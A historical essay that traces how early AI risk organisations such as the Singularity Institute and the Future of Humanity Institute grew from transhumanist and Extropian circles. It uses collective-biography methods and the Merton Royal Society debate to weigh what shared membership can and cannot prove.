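# What early AI risk figures belonged to before, and what it shows about where the field came from

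## The organizations, the people and the dispute about origins

Research on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) started in a few small organizations in the 2000s, years before most universities or companies took an interest. Several of their founders had been transhumanists, who believe that people should use technology to extend human lifespan and abilities far beyond present limits. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, had spent much of his teens on a transhumanist mailing list. Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005, had helped to set up an international transhumanist association in 1998 and has written a history of the movement. These ties are public and hardly anyone contests them, but people disagree about what follows from them.

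### The organizations in order of founding

The Foresight Institute is the oldest of the groups. According to Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson, who were then married, founded it in 1986. That year Drexler also published *Engines of Creation*, a book about machines that would build objects from individual atoms. The founders wanted to prepare the world for this technology, called nanotechnology, and help introduce it safely. Their organization thus combined hope for a powerful technology with worry about its dangers fourteen years before anyone incorporated an institute for AI. It still operates, running grants, prizes and fellowships across several fields.

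The Extropy Institute grew out of a magazine, *Extropy*. Max More, a philosophy graduate who had moved from Britain to California, and Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, published the first issue in 1988, having coined the title as an opposite to "entropy". Accounts differ on when the institute began. Bostrom gives 1992. The institute's president, Natasha Vita-More, gave 1990 in *Next Steps*, the letter that announced its closure. Reason's *Extropy Institute Closes* puts its lifespan at 17 years, which would mean it began in 1989. The best guess is 1990, because Vita-More wrote from inside the institute, but she was recalling the date sixteen years later, and a founding charter or tax filing would be better evidence. The board voted unanimously to close the institute on the ground that its mission was "essentially completed", and History News Network's *Extropy Institute closing doors*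 reported the closure on May 9, 2006.

More people met the Extropians through their email list, begun in 1991, than through the institute. Bostrom thinks the list was perhaps the most important thing the institute ran, and recalls that many people first came across transhumanist views there in the mid-1990s. McClellan (1995) profiled the movement in *The Tomorrow People*, for the British newspaper *The Observer*. At the time, the institute had about 360 paid-up members and occupied an upstairs room in More's apartment, and another 500 or so people followed the list. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a 2026 post on the forum Less Wrong, counts about 130,000 messages in the surviving archive, from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. The list later had technical trouble and restarted on a new platform as extropy-chat, whose archive begins about a year and a half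 after the earlier one stops. Someone whose name is missing from these archives may still have posted during the gap, or read the list for years without posting.

Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998. For its first few years it was loosely organized, with online discussion, shared documents and an annual conference. After a meeting in 2001, the sociologist James Hughes became its secretary, and it adopted a constitution and incorporated as a nonprofit. By Bostrom's count, it had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries in 2005. It is now called Humanity+.

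Yudkowsky meanwhile set up smaller and stricter mailing lists of his own. The first, in April 1999, was for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring about the Singularity, the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence transforms the world. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) called the Extropians list "as much as anything, the original parent of this list", but complained that it had too little talk of what to do now, too few people with resources and too many poor posts. He directed discussion of philosophy, ethics and whether a future was desirable to the Extropians list. The new group's goal was very different from research on risk, since he committed it to reaching the Singularity "as fast as possible".

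Yudkowsky's next list, SL4, had a broader subject. According to Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*, it covered transhumanism, superintelligent AI and existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. The initials stand for "Shock Level Four", from a scale Yudkowsky had devised. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: META*, explained that the scale measured which future technologies a person could accept calmly, regardless of how much they knew about them. Rice dates the first SL4 email to 6 February 2000. LessWrong's own history page says "around 2001", but that is too late, because Greg A (2000), in *washington post article*, was answering a message that another member had sent to the list on 12 March 2000. SL4 stayed on friendly terms with the older movement. The Extropy Institute lent it a server for its first live chat in February 2002,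 according to Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*. By 2011 almost nobody posted on the list.

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. Ten months earlier, in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, Yudkowsky (1999) had asked the Extropians list who founded the older Extropy and Foresight institutes, how they incorporated, where they found their first funders and what their charters said. The message shows that Yudkowsky looked to them as possible models, but not whether anybody supplied the charters or whether the new institute copied anything from them. Yudkowsky was the institute's main researcher, while others ran it, including Tyler Emerson from 2004 and Luke Muehlhauser from 2011. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute since 2013.

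FHI opened at Oxford in 2005 with Bostrom as director and funding, at first for three years, from the author and philanthropist James Martin. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history, Sandberg (2024), one of its longest-serving researchers, recalls only three salaried researchers besides the director in the early years. Their main subject was the ethics of human enhancement. FHI members had long talked about risks from AI, but by Sandberg's account AI became a major research focus only around 2010 or 2011, while Bostrom was writing *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI shut on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, the institute blamed the university's Faculty of Philosophy, which froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020 and declined to renew the remaining contracts in 2023.

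The idea of existential risk is older than FHI. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough credits the institute with introducing the concept, but FHI's own list of key papers marks Bostrom's 2002 article on the subject as "pre-FHI". That article appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which was originally the World Transhumanist Association's *Journal of Transhumanism*.

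Two blogs connected these circles. The economist Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a group blog on how to reason well, in November 2006, and Sandberg lists it among FHI's outreach projects. An early snapshot of the blog shows 21 contributors. At least five had been on the Extropians list: Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hanson, Sandberg and the programmer Hal Finney. Others, including the economist Justin Wolfers and the philosopher Guy Kahane, came from elsewhere. Overcoming Bias later became Hanson's personal blog. Yudkowsky used his posts from it to seed Less Wrong, a community forum that opened in early 2009. Activity on Less Wrong peaked between 2011 and 2013 and then declined. The site moved to new software in 2017 and is still running.

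Effective altruism came last, organized from about 2009 as a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Its first groups were mostly concerned with poverty. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, launched Giving What We Can with William MacAskill in November 2009 and asked members to pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities. MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started the careers service 80,000 Hours in 2011, and the two groups formed the Centre for Effective Altruism that year as their parent organization. FHI's closing statement lists effective altruism among the ideas the institute helped to germinate, but this is the institute's account of its own influence. Ord worked at FHI, which was also in Oxford, but a shared colleague and city are weaker evidence than a dated record of who did what.

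### Extropians and the World Transhumanist Association

In his history, Bostrom distinguishes the Extropians from the World Transhumanist Association in two ways. Outsiders often treat them as one movement because so many of the same people passed through both.

One difference between the extropians and Bostrom and Pearce's transhumanist association was political. Max More built extropianism on five principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Spontaneous order is the free-market idea, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that people dealing freely with one another produce a workable order without a planner. It gave the movement what Bostrom calls "a clear libertarian flavor". More later replaced it with "open society", a principle that opposes authoritarian control without prescribing a market for everything.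 Bostrom and Pearce meant their association to serve transhumanists "across the political spectrum". The early contributors to its documents included Kathryn Aegis, a feminist and disability rights activist, and Pearce himself, a utilitarian whose main cause was abolishing suffering in humans and animals.

The two groups also differed in manner. McClellan met Extropians who had new names (More was born Max O'Connor), a greeting ("Upward and Outward!") and a handshake that ended with arms raised towards the ceiling. More told McClellan that private ownership of the oceans and the air would lead to more rational use of them. Bostrom and Pearce wanted something "more mature and academically respectable", free of the "cultishness" that some critics saw in earlier gatherings. They began with a short declaration of principles and a long list of frequently asked questions, and more than fifty people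 commented on drafts of the list. They also published a scholarly journal.

Bostrom helped found one of the two bodies, so he had a reason to stress the contrast. The Extropians described themselves more mildly. The Extropy Institute's *Principles of Extropy*, in a late version, disclaims any "particular beliefs, technologies, or policies" and says the world does not need "another totalistic dogma". Yet people with no stake in the association confirm the political part of Bostrom's account. McClellan called the Extropians libertarians in 1995. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, noted that the institute formally avoided any political philosophy but attracted many libertarians, and the notice mourning it on History News Network described it as a libertarian organization.

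Still, the two groups overlapped, and a person could belong to both. More contributed to the association's list of questions, as did Sandberg, a regular on the Extropians mailing list. Calling someone "a former Extropian" does not establish their politics or how seriously they took the rest of the programme.

### Three accounts of the same overlap

In the most critical account, work on AI risk is transhumanism under a new name. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres have built this charge into the acronym TESCREAL. Some admirers of the Extropians also claim a strong continuity, but they mean it as praise. *A double feature on the extropians*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes them as an influence on both effective altruism and the rationalist community around Less Wrong, and counts Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hanson and Drexler among the prominent members. It uses "member" for several quite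 different ties to the group, from paying dues to sending emails.

On a second account, AI risk work grew from the same people but changed in substance. Scholars of transhumanism come close to saying this. Taillandier (2021), in *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales*, finds three distinct ideas of the posthuman future in transhumanist writing since the 1960s, where critics tend to see one. *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* sorts transhumanist visions into libertarian, liberal and conservative kinds, and includes among them the effort to reduce existential risk to preserve intelligence and civilization. This classification supports a change of substance, since none of More's five principles concerns a danger to guard against. But it also treats the concern with existential risk as one of transhumanism's later forms, which a critic could readily accept.

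The third account treats the shared membership as incidental, because people curious about the far future had few places to meet in the 1990s and so met on the same lists, whatever they believed. Hanson raised a version of this view in July 1996, when More posted the Extropian principles to the list. In *The Extropian Principles*, Hanson (1996) wondered how far the people there actually shared those principles, and guessed that they mainly shared technical understanding and a willingness to think carefully about the future. Bostrom likewise remembers the list as a hangout for some people who "were not necessarily joiners". Both remarks come from participants and neither is based on a count of opinions, but they make it unsafe to infer people's beliefs from their membership of the list.

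### Who counts

Choosing between these accounts requires more than anecdotes about Bostrom and Yudkowsky, because any movement has a few founders with colourful pasts. The better method is collective biography, or prosopography, which means asking the same questions about the life of every member of a defined group. The group here consists of the founders, paid research and executive staff, and formal advisers or associates of the Singularity Institute, FHI and the first effective altruist groups that worked on AI, up to the end of 2014.

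Formal positions make a usable boundary because staff pages, annual reports and tax filings record them with names and dates. Hanson counts as a research associate of FHI, even though he made his career as an economist elsewhere. Finney was an Extropian regular and wrote for Overcoming Bias, but he does not count on that basis alone. Speaking at a conference is not enough either, so Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, does not count as a member of FHI for having addressed an FHI conference in 2011. The count also excludes donors, blog commenters and silent readers of the lists, however much they mattered.

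The numbers are small, especially in the early years. When FHI's core staff was a director and three salaried researchers, one new hire could substantially change the proportion of former transhumanists. The count stops at the end of 2014 because the field's recruitment changed soon afterwards. *Superintelligence* had just made the subject widely known, and more academic computer scientists and company researchers began to join. Many of them had been too young to read a mailing list in 1995.

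## How to grade an affiliation and what a count of members can prove

The roster establishes whose lives to examine, but not what to ask about each person or what the answers could prove. Historians have worked on both problems for over a century in studies of parliaments, churches and scientific societies. One of their longest disputes was about the religion of the first members of the Royal Society.

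### Collective biography step by step

The historian Lawrence Stone described the procedure in a 1971 essay, "Prosopography", quoted on the China Biographical Database's *Prosopography* page. The researcher chooses a group, asks about its members' family, education, wealth, occupation, religion and so on, and looks for patterns in the answers. According to Information Matters' *Prosopography for Mapping Science and Visibilizing Invisible Colleges Part 1* (2021), Stone thought this could uncover the interests and connections beneath political rhetoric, and could also show what sort of people enter an office or association and how that changes. Critics who look for transhumanism behind the public arguments about AI risk have the first use in mind, while a count of an institute's staff is an example of the second.

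In *Prosopography as a Research Tool in History of Science* (1974), Shapin and Thackray took up the method to study the British scientific community of 1700 to 1900. They valued it as a way to connect what scientists did with the society around them, a connection they thought historians had grossly underestimated.

A researcher has to choose the group of people to study before looking for ties, and on grounds that have nothing to do with those ties. Someone who starts by looking for AI people who were once Extropians will end up with a list made up entirely of former Extropians. The University of Oxford's *Prosopography for Beginners* puts the choice of group, sources and questions into a single opening stage, because the surviving sources limit the questions anyone can usefully ask. For example, a researcher can use a mailing-list archive to find out whether someone posted, but seldom whether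 they believed in the Extropian principles.

The researcher then asks the same questions about everyone and searches the same archives for each person. Journalists and admirers have gone through Bostrom's early life in detail, but hardly anyone has done so for a research assistant who stayed two years. Without a uniform search, the famous person will look better connected merely because more people have looked into his past. The questions should also cover ties unrelated to transhumanism, such as university departments, software jobs and other clubs, because otherwise the study can find only one kind of origin.

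Some answers will be missing and will need their own category. Not having searched for a person's ties is different from searching and finding none, but neither shows that the person had none.

The last step is comparison. Aylmer, in *Prosopography and seventeenth-century England*, recalls D. Brunton and D. H. Pennington's study of the Long Parliament, which first met in 1640 and split when civil war broke out. They sorted 538 of its members into future Royalists and future Parliamentarians and found no social or economic difference between the two sides, but the Royalists' median age was 36 and the Parliamentarians' was 47. If they had studied only the Parliamentarians, they would not have known that the group's average age was distinctive. Brunton and Pennington did not explain the gap. Other historians offered competing explanations, and Aylmer was sceptical of at least one of them.

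Aylmer also warns that when two traits go together in a group, neither necessarily causes the other, because something else may cause both. For example, a teenager's interest in computers could lead them to a futurist mailing list in 1996 and to an AI institute in 2004 without the list having led them to the institute.

### The Puritans in the Royal Society

In 1938 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that Puritanism had helped science to grow in seventeenth-century England. Puritans were Protestants who wanted to rid the Church of England of what remained of Catholicism. Merton thought their regard for useful work, and for nature as God's creation, had made science respectable. He tested this idea on the early members, or Fellows, of the Royal Society, which a group of scientists founded soon after the monarchy returned in 1660. *The Three Merton Theses* (2007) calls this test the "crucial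 experiment" in his book. Of the 68 members of 1663 whose religion was known, 42 (62%) were Puritans, although Puritans were a fairly small minority in the country.

Merton's percentage leaves out members whose religion was unknown. Hunter (1976), in *The Social Basis and Changing Fortunes of an Early Scientific Institution*, puts the membership in 1663 at 131, which means about 63 people were left out. The Puritan share would be 32% if none of them was a Puritan and 80% if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but Puritans could have been a minority.

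Lotte Mulligan counted again in 1973 and came close to the opposite result. Of the 162 Fellows who were over 16 when the Civil War began in 1642, she classed 85 as royalists, 38 as supporters of Parliament, the side most Puritans favoured, and 39 as neither. Her typical Fellow was a royalist, an Anglican and a gentleman with a university education. But she counted political allegiance, whereas Merton had counted religion. Her group was also different, and must include people elected after 1663, because the Society had fewer than 162 members then.

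Much of the quarrel was over how to define "Puritan". An essay in The New York Review of Books (1978) criticizes one scholar for a definition that would have excluded John Milton, and another for assuming that no future bishop could have been a Puritan. That assumption would exclude John Wilkins, a founder of the Society. Wilkins was Oliver Cromwell's brother-in-law and ran an Oxford college under the republic, then became a bishop after the king's return. By the 1660s, according to the essay, most of the early Fellows had something in their past to hide, so their later professions of loyalty are poor evidence of what they had once believed.

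"Transhumanist" is an equally loose term. It can mean an officer of the World Transhumanist Association, someone who argued about cryonics by email, or anyone who would like to live to 150. A researcher can therefore get a high count by using the widest meaning or a low one by requiring a signed declaration.

Charles Webster also objected to Mulligan's figures. Hunter reports that Webster thought most Fellows had no distinctive scientific interests and an active core of fewer than twenty drove the research. Five of the ten most active members had supported Parliament, a much larger share than 38 out of 162.

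Hunter's own objection applies to even the most careful count of the Fellows, because they were a poor sample of the people who cared about science. Londoners joined far more readily than enthusiasts in the provinces. Instrument makers worked closely with the Society but almost never became Fellows, while noblemen got in without scrutiny. Merton's comparison with the English population therefore mixes the effect of religion with the effects of rank and where people lived. It would be fairer to compare the Fellows with other educated Londoners who had similar connections, but even that would be rough because, as Aylmer notes, nobody can gather a random control group from the seventeenth century.

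None of this refutes Merton, who claimed much less than most critics supposed, as Shapin (1988) shows in *Understanding the Merton Thesis*. Merton held that Puritanism was a major but not the only support for science in one country at one time, and that another movement could have played the same role. He also traced the effect to underlying attitudes, which he called sentiments, and not to church membership or doctrine. A head count measures such attitudes only indirectly, so neither Merton's 62% nor Mulligan's figures could settle whether the thesis is true.

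### Five grades and a date

To deal with the problem of nominal members, Hunter used the Society's minutes and account books to grade all 426 Fellows elected between 1660 and 1685 by how much they had done at meetings. His scale ran from "very active" to "inactive". A Fellow mentioned in the minutes perhaps a dozen times in a decade was "fairly active", and someone mentioned once or twice was "barely active". Hunter admitted that the labels were somewhat subjective, but any reader can check them against the same minutes.

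Ties to transhumanist groups need a similar scale, with room for people who wrote to a list and for people who ran an organization.

| Grade | Evidence that puts a person in it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No trace found | A search of named sources turned up nothing | The person may have read in silence or used another name |
| Reader or subscriber | The person's own account, a subscriber list or a few scattered messages | How much they read, and whether they agreed |
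| Regular poster | Dated messages over many months | Whether they shared the movement's aims |
| Adviser or paying member | A membership roll, a list of advisers or an annual report | Whether they did anything beyond lending a name or paying |
| Officer or employee | A charter, tax filing, staff page or announcement of the appointment | Whether the post had any bearing on later work |

Occasional posters count as readers, because one message proves little more than that its sender was on the list that week. The line between occasional and regular posters is a matter of judgement, as it was for Hunter. A person can also have different grades in different organizations, so each affiliation needs its own entry.

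The scale measures formal commitment, not involvement. Elias Ashmole, the antiquary and collector, paid his Royal Society subscriptions regularly, yet Hunter found hardly any evidence that he came to a meeting after his admission. Even at the best of times, only about two-thirds of the most active Fellows paid regularly. Someone who wrote a thousand messages to the Extropians list but never joined the institute would rank below someone who paid for membership and did nothing else. Where evidence of both commitment and involvement exists, the entry should give both.

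Each tie also needs a date relative to the person's work on AI. A tie that came before might help explain how the person came to that work. One that began during it may mean only that two circles had started to mix, and one that came afterwards cannot explain the person's entry. The date a tie ended matters too. Hunter noticed that newly elected Fellows tended to be active for a year or two and then drift away, and mailing lists lose people the same way. A full entry for Bostrom would list him as an officer of the World Transhumanist Association from 1998, seven years before FHI opened.

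### Minsky, Kurzweil and the "notable members"

Wikipedia names eleven "notable members" of the Extropians list. They include Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hanson, Drexler, Finney and Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks. The two best known in AI are Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, and Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularized the idea of the Singularity. If all eleven were active, the list would look like a meeting place for much of the later field.

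Calling someone a "member" of the extropians mailing list doesn't show how involved they were. Wikipedia describes the list as a channel through which members received news from the Extropy Institute and talked with one another, so a "notable member" might have paid dues, posted daily or just received the mail. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* also gives the names, but it takes them from Wikipedia and so adds no evidence. Aylmer would accept a fact as reliable beyond reasonable doubt only when at least two independent sources confirm it, since otherwise everything may rest on a single error.

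Some of the eleven pass the test easily. Hanson replied to More about the Extropian principles in a message dated July 1996. Ten months before founding his own institute, Yudkowsky asked how the older ones had incorporated. One dated message would grade each of them only as a reader, and a series of messages would raise the grade. Drexler was an officer of the Foresight Institute from 1986, which is a strong tie to a different organization but doesn't show that he posted to this list.

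Minsky and Kurzweil are listed without a date, message or count. Neither should be graded until somebody has searched the archive for messages he sent. The search has to be by sender, because a search for the names alone would also return messages from other people on the futurist list, who were likely to discuss both men, quote them and forward their articles. Until then, the correct entry is "not searched", which is weaker than "no trace found".

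Famous names deserve extra suspicion because a group can use them to promote itself. Hunter documents how the Royal Society courted eminent people, enrolled the king and two princes, and sent its printed membership lists abroad as advertisements. Centuries later, the *Dictionary of National Biography* was still citing membership as a sign of intellectual interests in people who may have joined because it was fashionable. Extropians who wanted their movement to look serious had a motive to mention Minsky, as do critics who want it to look powerful.

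Even a large number of messages from Minsky would do little to support a claim of descent. He had worked on AI since the 1950s, so any tie they showed would have come after he started and could not have brought him to the subject.

### What the list archive contains

Searching by sender has become much easier. In 2026 a programmer working with the AI model Claude built a searchable interface for the original Extropians archive. Wei Dai, one of the original participants, already hosted an index, but it was hard to navigate, and the raw data was available only as a bulk download. The programmer later added extropy-chat, bringing the total to 256,000 messages over 20 years.

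Visitors can read whole threads or everything that one author sent. The programmer also converted each message into a list of numbers that reflects its subject, then used these lists to group similar messages and label the groups. The subject tags are based on keywords, so the number of messages tagged "AI" measures how often people used certain words. Someone would have to read those messages to find out how many were about danger.

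With 130,000 messages from 2,000 authors over eight years, the original archive averages about 45 messages a day and 65 per author. An author who wrote 65 messages was not necessarily typical, because the average would be the same if 100 regulars had written 1,000 messages each and the other 1,900 authors about 16 each. The figure of 2,000 is also a count of names, so a person who changed name or address may appear twice unless someone has merged the entries. Hunter had trouble matching names to people even in a much smaller group. Seven of the 426 Fellows could not be traced at all, and several others might have been any of two or three men with the same name.

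Silent readers are the largest gap. The Royal Society's minutes help show how large such a gap can be, because they normally record who spoke but not who merely attended. The secretary listed everyone present only once in the period, on 28 March 1666. Of the 31 Fellows there, four would otherwise have seemed almost entirely inactive. The diary of John Evelyn, a founding Fellow, is another check. In the four years that Hunter compared, Evelyn noted attending 42 meetings, and the minutes mention him at only 11 of them. Evelyn was a talkative and prominent member, so the record of quieter people must be worse.

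An email archive is better than a minute book in one respect, since it keeps every word people wrote to the list. But it leaves out private messages and anything said at parties and conferences. Hunter found that much important discussion at the Royal Society took place in coffee-houses before and after the meetings. The Extropians' equivalent would be private email, where people were more likely to send a job offer or a request for money.

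### Backward and forward share

A researcher who has a roster and graded ties can calculate two proportions. The backward share, such as Merton's 62%, is the fraction of a later group that had belonged to an earlier one. The forward share is the fraction of the earlier group that went on to join the later one. Both have the same numerator, the number of people who belonged to both groups, but different denominators.

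A hypothetical institute has ten staff, six of whom had posted to a mailing list with 2,000 authors. The backward share is 6 out of 10, or 60%, and the forward share is 6 out of 2,000, or 0.3%. A writer could truthfully report either that most of the institute came from the list or that 99.7% of the list's authors never joined the institute. The backward share is evidence about where the institute found its people, and the forward share is evidence about what became of the people on the list.

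A tiny forward share does not by itself show that the link was weak. The invented institute had only ten jobs, so the forward share could not have exceeded 0.5% even if it had hired only list authors. To learn whether the list made any difference, the researcher has to know how often similar people who were not on it took the same path. Suppose 20,000 people were similar in age, training and interests but never posted, and the institute's other four staff came from among them. Their rate is 0.02%, so the list authors were 15 times as likely to join. If the pool of similar people was only 2,000, their rate is 0.2% and the list authors were only 1.5 times as likely to join. The overlap is six people in both cases, but the estimated advantage depends on whom the researcher counts as similar, and two honest researchers could disagree about the size of that group by a factor of ten.

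In a staff as small as FHI's first one, a single hire can change the backward share a lot. If two people out of four had once been transhumanists, the share is 50%, and the next appointment will move it to 40% or 60%. A complete roster has no sampling error, but its percentages can still depend on one person's decision to take a job elsewhere, so every percentage should appear with its raw numbers. Including advisers can also change the share. Founders tend to ask people they already know, so advisers are likely to share the founders' old ties more often than staff hired through an advertisement.

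Uneven survival of records distorts both shares, sometimes upward and sometimes downward. Suppose that two of the four remaining staff had posted only during a gap in the archive. The researcher will then report a backward share of 60% when the true share is 80%. Fame can raise the reported share, because people search the early emails of someone who became important and ignore everyone else's. Records distort the forward share mostly by undercounting the earlier group. If 3,000 people read the invented list without ever posting, the group had 5,000 members, and its eight joiners were 0.16% of them, about half the share that the surviving record suggests.

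The forward share can also rise for decades after a list closes, as former members change careers, so a count that stops at the end of 2014 misses anyone who moved into AI work in 2016.

### Five things that can pass between groups

Shared members are only one kind of continuity. Anyone who claims that one group descends from another should say what passed between them. There are five main candidates, and each needs its own evidence.

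**People** pass from one group to another when someone active in the earlier group helps to found or run the later one. The clearest case is Bostrom, who was a founder of the World Transhumanist Association and then of FHI. The dates of a person's roles in the two groups are enough to show this link, but they don't show that the person brought along the earlier group's purposes.

**Institutions** pass when the later group takes over something the earlier one owned or built, such as a legal charter, a journal, a mailing list or a server. The World Transhumanist Association's journal carried on under a new title and published Bostrom's 2002 article on existential risk. The Extropy Institute lent SL4 a server for one live chat, which is a much smaller example.

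A record of **money** needs a donor, a recipient, a date and preferably an amount. It deserves separate treatment because funders and workers are often different people. Hunter found that the Royal Society's expertise and money came from sections of the membership that only partly overlapped. An institute could likewise have been staffed by former Extropians and funded by someone who had never heard of the Extropians, or the reverse.

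**Ideas** are the hardest to trace, since two people can reach the same thought separately or take it from the same novel. A citation, a shared unusual term, or the author's own account of where an argument came from is good evidence. Resemblance alone is weak evidence, and so is sharing a forum. Aylmer makes the same point about universities, where a student at the same college as a brilliant tutor may have learned nothing from him.

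**Recruits** are newcomers who keep arriving from the earlier group after the later one is founded. The founders may all have come from one place and then hired from everywhere else, so a researcher has to sort the staff by year of arrival to detect recruits. A backward share that starts at 80% and falls to 10% within a decade would mean that the old movement supplied most of the founders but few of the later staff.

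Any of these five can be present without the others, so each needs its own evidence. If two people moved from a mailing list to an institute, a critic still has to show that the list's politics moved with them. A defender who shows that the institute's money came from somewhere else still needs separate evidence about where its ideas came from.

### The genetic fallacy

Even if all five had passed from the Extropians to the first AI institutes, the worry about AI could still be correct. Judging a belief true or false by where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Anyone can examine the premises of the argument that a capable machine with a badly chosen goal would resist correction, without knowing which mailing list it first appeared on. It is the same fallacy to accept a claim because its author worked at Oxford.

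Merton thought religion had helped make science respectable, but he denied that this support explained the discoveries of Newton or Boyle, as Shapin stresses. Collective biography makes it easy to lose this distinction because it records people's connections but not their reasons. Lewis Namier explained eighteenth-century politicians largely by their families, patrons and interests, and the historian Herbert Butterfield accused him of having taken "the mind out of history". A study of AI researchers that recorded their past affiliations but ignored their arguments would deserve the same criticism.

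Origins are still legitimate evidence in some circumstances, the simplest being when people have to rely on someone's word. Most people cannot check a forecast about AI themselves and must decide how far to trust the forecaster, so the forecaster's record, interests and earlier commitments are relevant. These stop mattering once people can test the claim directly.

The origins of experts' views also affect how much weight their agreement deserves. Ten researchers who reached the same conclusion separately make a stronger case than ten who took it from one another on the same mailing list in 1999. When someone cites the number of worried experts, a critic can therefore fairly ask about their shared history and how many of them formed their opinions independently.

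A critic can make a more damaging argument from origins, that a group would have held its belief whatever the facts were. If so, the group's conviction is not evidence that the belief is true. A membership record cannot establish this, so the critic would have to show how members dealt with contrary evidence, for example whether they changed their forecasts when a prediction failed or drove out people who disagreed.

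The backgrounds of a field's founders can help explain which questions they asked first and which they neglected. Programmers and philosophers may have given less thought to labour law or policing than trade unionists would have. That is a good reason to look for omissions, but showing that something important is missing requires knowledge of labour law, not of the founders.

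## The founders and first staff of the Singularity Institute, 2000 to 2005

Emails from all three founders of the Singularity Institute show that they were on the Extropians list by the end of 1998, about a year and a half before they started the institute. In September 2000 Yudkowsky told the list that he and his colleagues meant to build a superintelligence, though some later accounts describe the institute as an AI safety organization from the start. Over the next few years he came to see AI itself as the danger, while still working with people from the same circle.

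### Yudkowsky before the institute

Yudkowsky met many of these ideas in books before he met any Extropians. He wrote in *Raised in Technophilia* (2008) that *A Step Farther Out*, which he read at nine, was a major childhood influence. In that book, the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle was responding to predictions that the Earth would run out of resources and that famines would follow. Yudkowsky concluded that scientists and engineers had produced nearly every improvement in ordinary life, and that people who called for caution usually wanted either applause or a ban. At eleven he read *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, Ed Regis's book about transhumanist technologies.

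The idea of the Singularity came from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In a November 1996 email quoted in Sullivan (1996), *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, Yudkowsky said he had first found it in Vinge's postscript to a short story. The rest of this reading history comes from his adult recollections. If they are right, the list gave him people to argue with about the future of technology but was not the source of his interest in it.

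Yudkowsky wrote the first version of the essay "Staring into the Singularity" on 18 November 1996, when he was 17, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Ten days later he posted to the list a letter for a man whom *Fortune* had interviewed about nanotechnology (Yudkowsky 1996, *Nanotechnology*). Its short argument for the Singularity was that computers double in power every eighteen months, and that once they do the research themselves, they will double every eighteen months of their own subjective time. A machine twice as fast would do that much thinking in nine months, its successor in four and a half, and so on. The intervals add up to three years (18 + 9 + 4.5 + ... = 36 months), at which point computing power would become infinite.

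Yudkowsky put the human brain at 10¹⁷ operations a second and the computers of the day at 10¹². Closing that 100,000-fold gap takes about 17 doublings, or 25 years. Adding the last three years gives roughly 2025, his date for the Singularity. He admitted in the same letter that the arguments were "actually totally implausible" and referred the reader to his essay for fuller ones. He offered faster thought, better memory and freedom from pain, and included no warning.

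Yudkowsky then proposed an outline for a standard letter that members of the list could send to outsiders, on the condition that "We are not to mention the word 'Extropian' unless necessary". He explained that they were packaging the idea of the Singularity and "not the cult phenomenon". Damien Sullivan quoted these lines in his reply of 1 December and answered that some members might think the strong version of the Singularity was more cultish than extropianism.

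A critic could fairly cite this exchange as an early case of a transhumanist hiding the label. Yudkowsky had written "Extropians" in his letter two days earlier, so leaving it out was a decision about publicity. The exchange also shows that he already cared more about one idea than about the movement that discussed it.

The list affected his work more directly in 1998. Robin Hanson invited 34 people, including Yudkowsky, to comment on Vinge's 1993 essay about the Singularity. Thirteen did, Vinge responded, and the discussion continued on the Extropians list. Yudkowsky thought that Max More had underestimated how different from humans an AI would probably be. This disagreement prompted him to begin *Coding a Transhuman AI*, his first long account of how to build a machine that could improve its own program. This is a documented case of an idea that grew out of an argument among Extropians,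 though Yudkowsky was arguing against More, the movement's best-known thinker.

Yudkowsky had no degree or academic post and, by a later colleague's account, no formal education after high school. His first research title, "Research Fellow", came from the institute he helped to found. He found money and criticism on mailing lists, whereas a doctoral student would find them through a supervisor and a department.

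When Yudkowsky set up his Singularitarian list in April 1999, he gave first priority to attracting "Internet tycoons", science-fiction authors and AI researchers. He said openly that the Singularitarians had too many brains relative to their money, and he expected to relax the entry standards for "any random millionaire" who was interested.

### Brian and Sabine Atkins

Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, was already on the Extropians list. He had founded Hypermart, which offered free web hosting to small businesses, and sold it within about a year to the internet company go2net. Hypermart had over 60,000 member businesses at the time, according to Internet News' *go2net Acquires Hypermart Business Hosting Service* (1998). The companies did not disclose the price. Go2net accounted for the deal as a pooling of interests, a method for mergers paid for mainly in shares, so Atkins's wealth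 probably depended at first on how highly investors valued internet companies.

In June 2000 another writer on the list asked Brian Atkins what he was doing "to further the cause". Atkins (2000) replied in *Re: Are you an extropian?* that he had given $10,000 each to the Extropy Institute and the Foresight Institute, and was now supporting Yudkowsky's research "indefinitely". He was about to turn 26 and had helped start a group of investors in Atlanta that backed new companies. His email is unusually good evidence that a committed Extropian was paying for AI work before the Singularity Institute existed, because he named the recipients and gave the amounts of two gifts, although he did not say how much Yudkowsky received.

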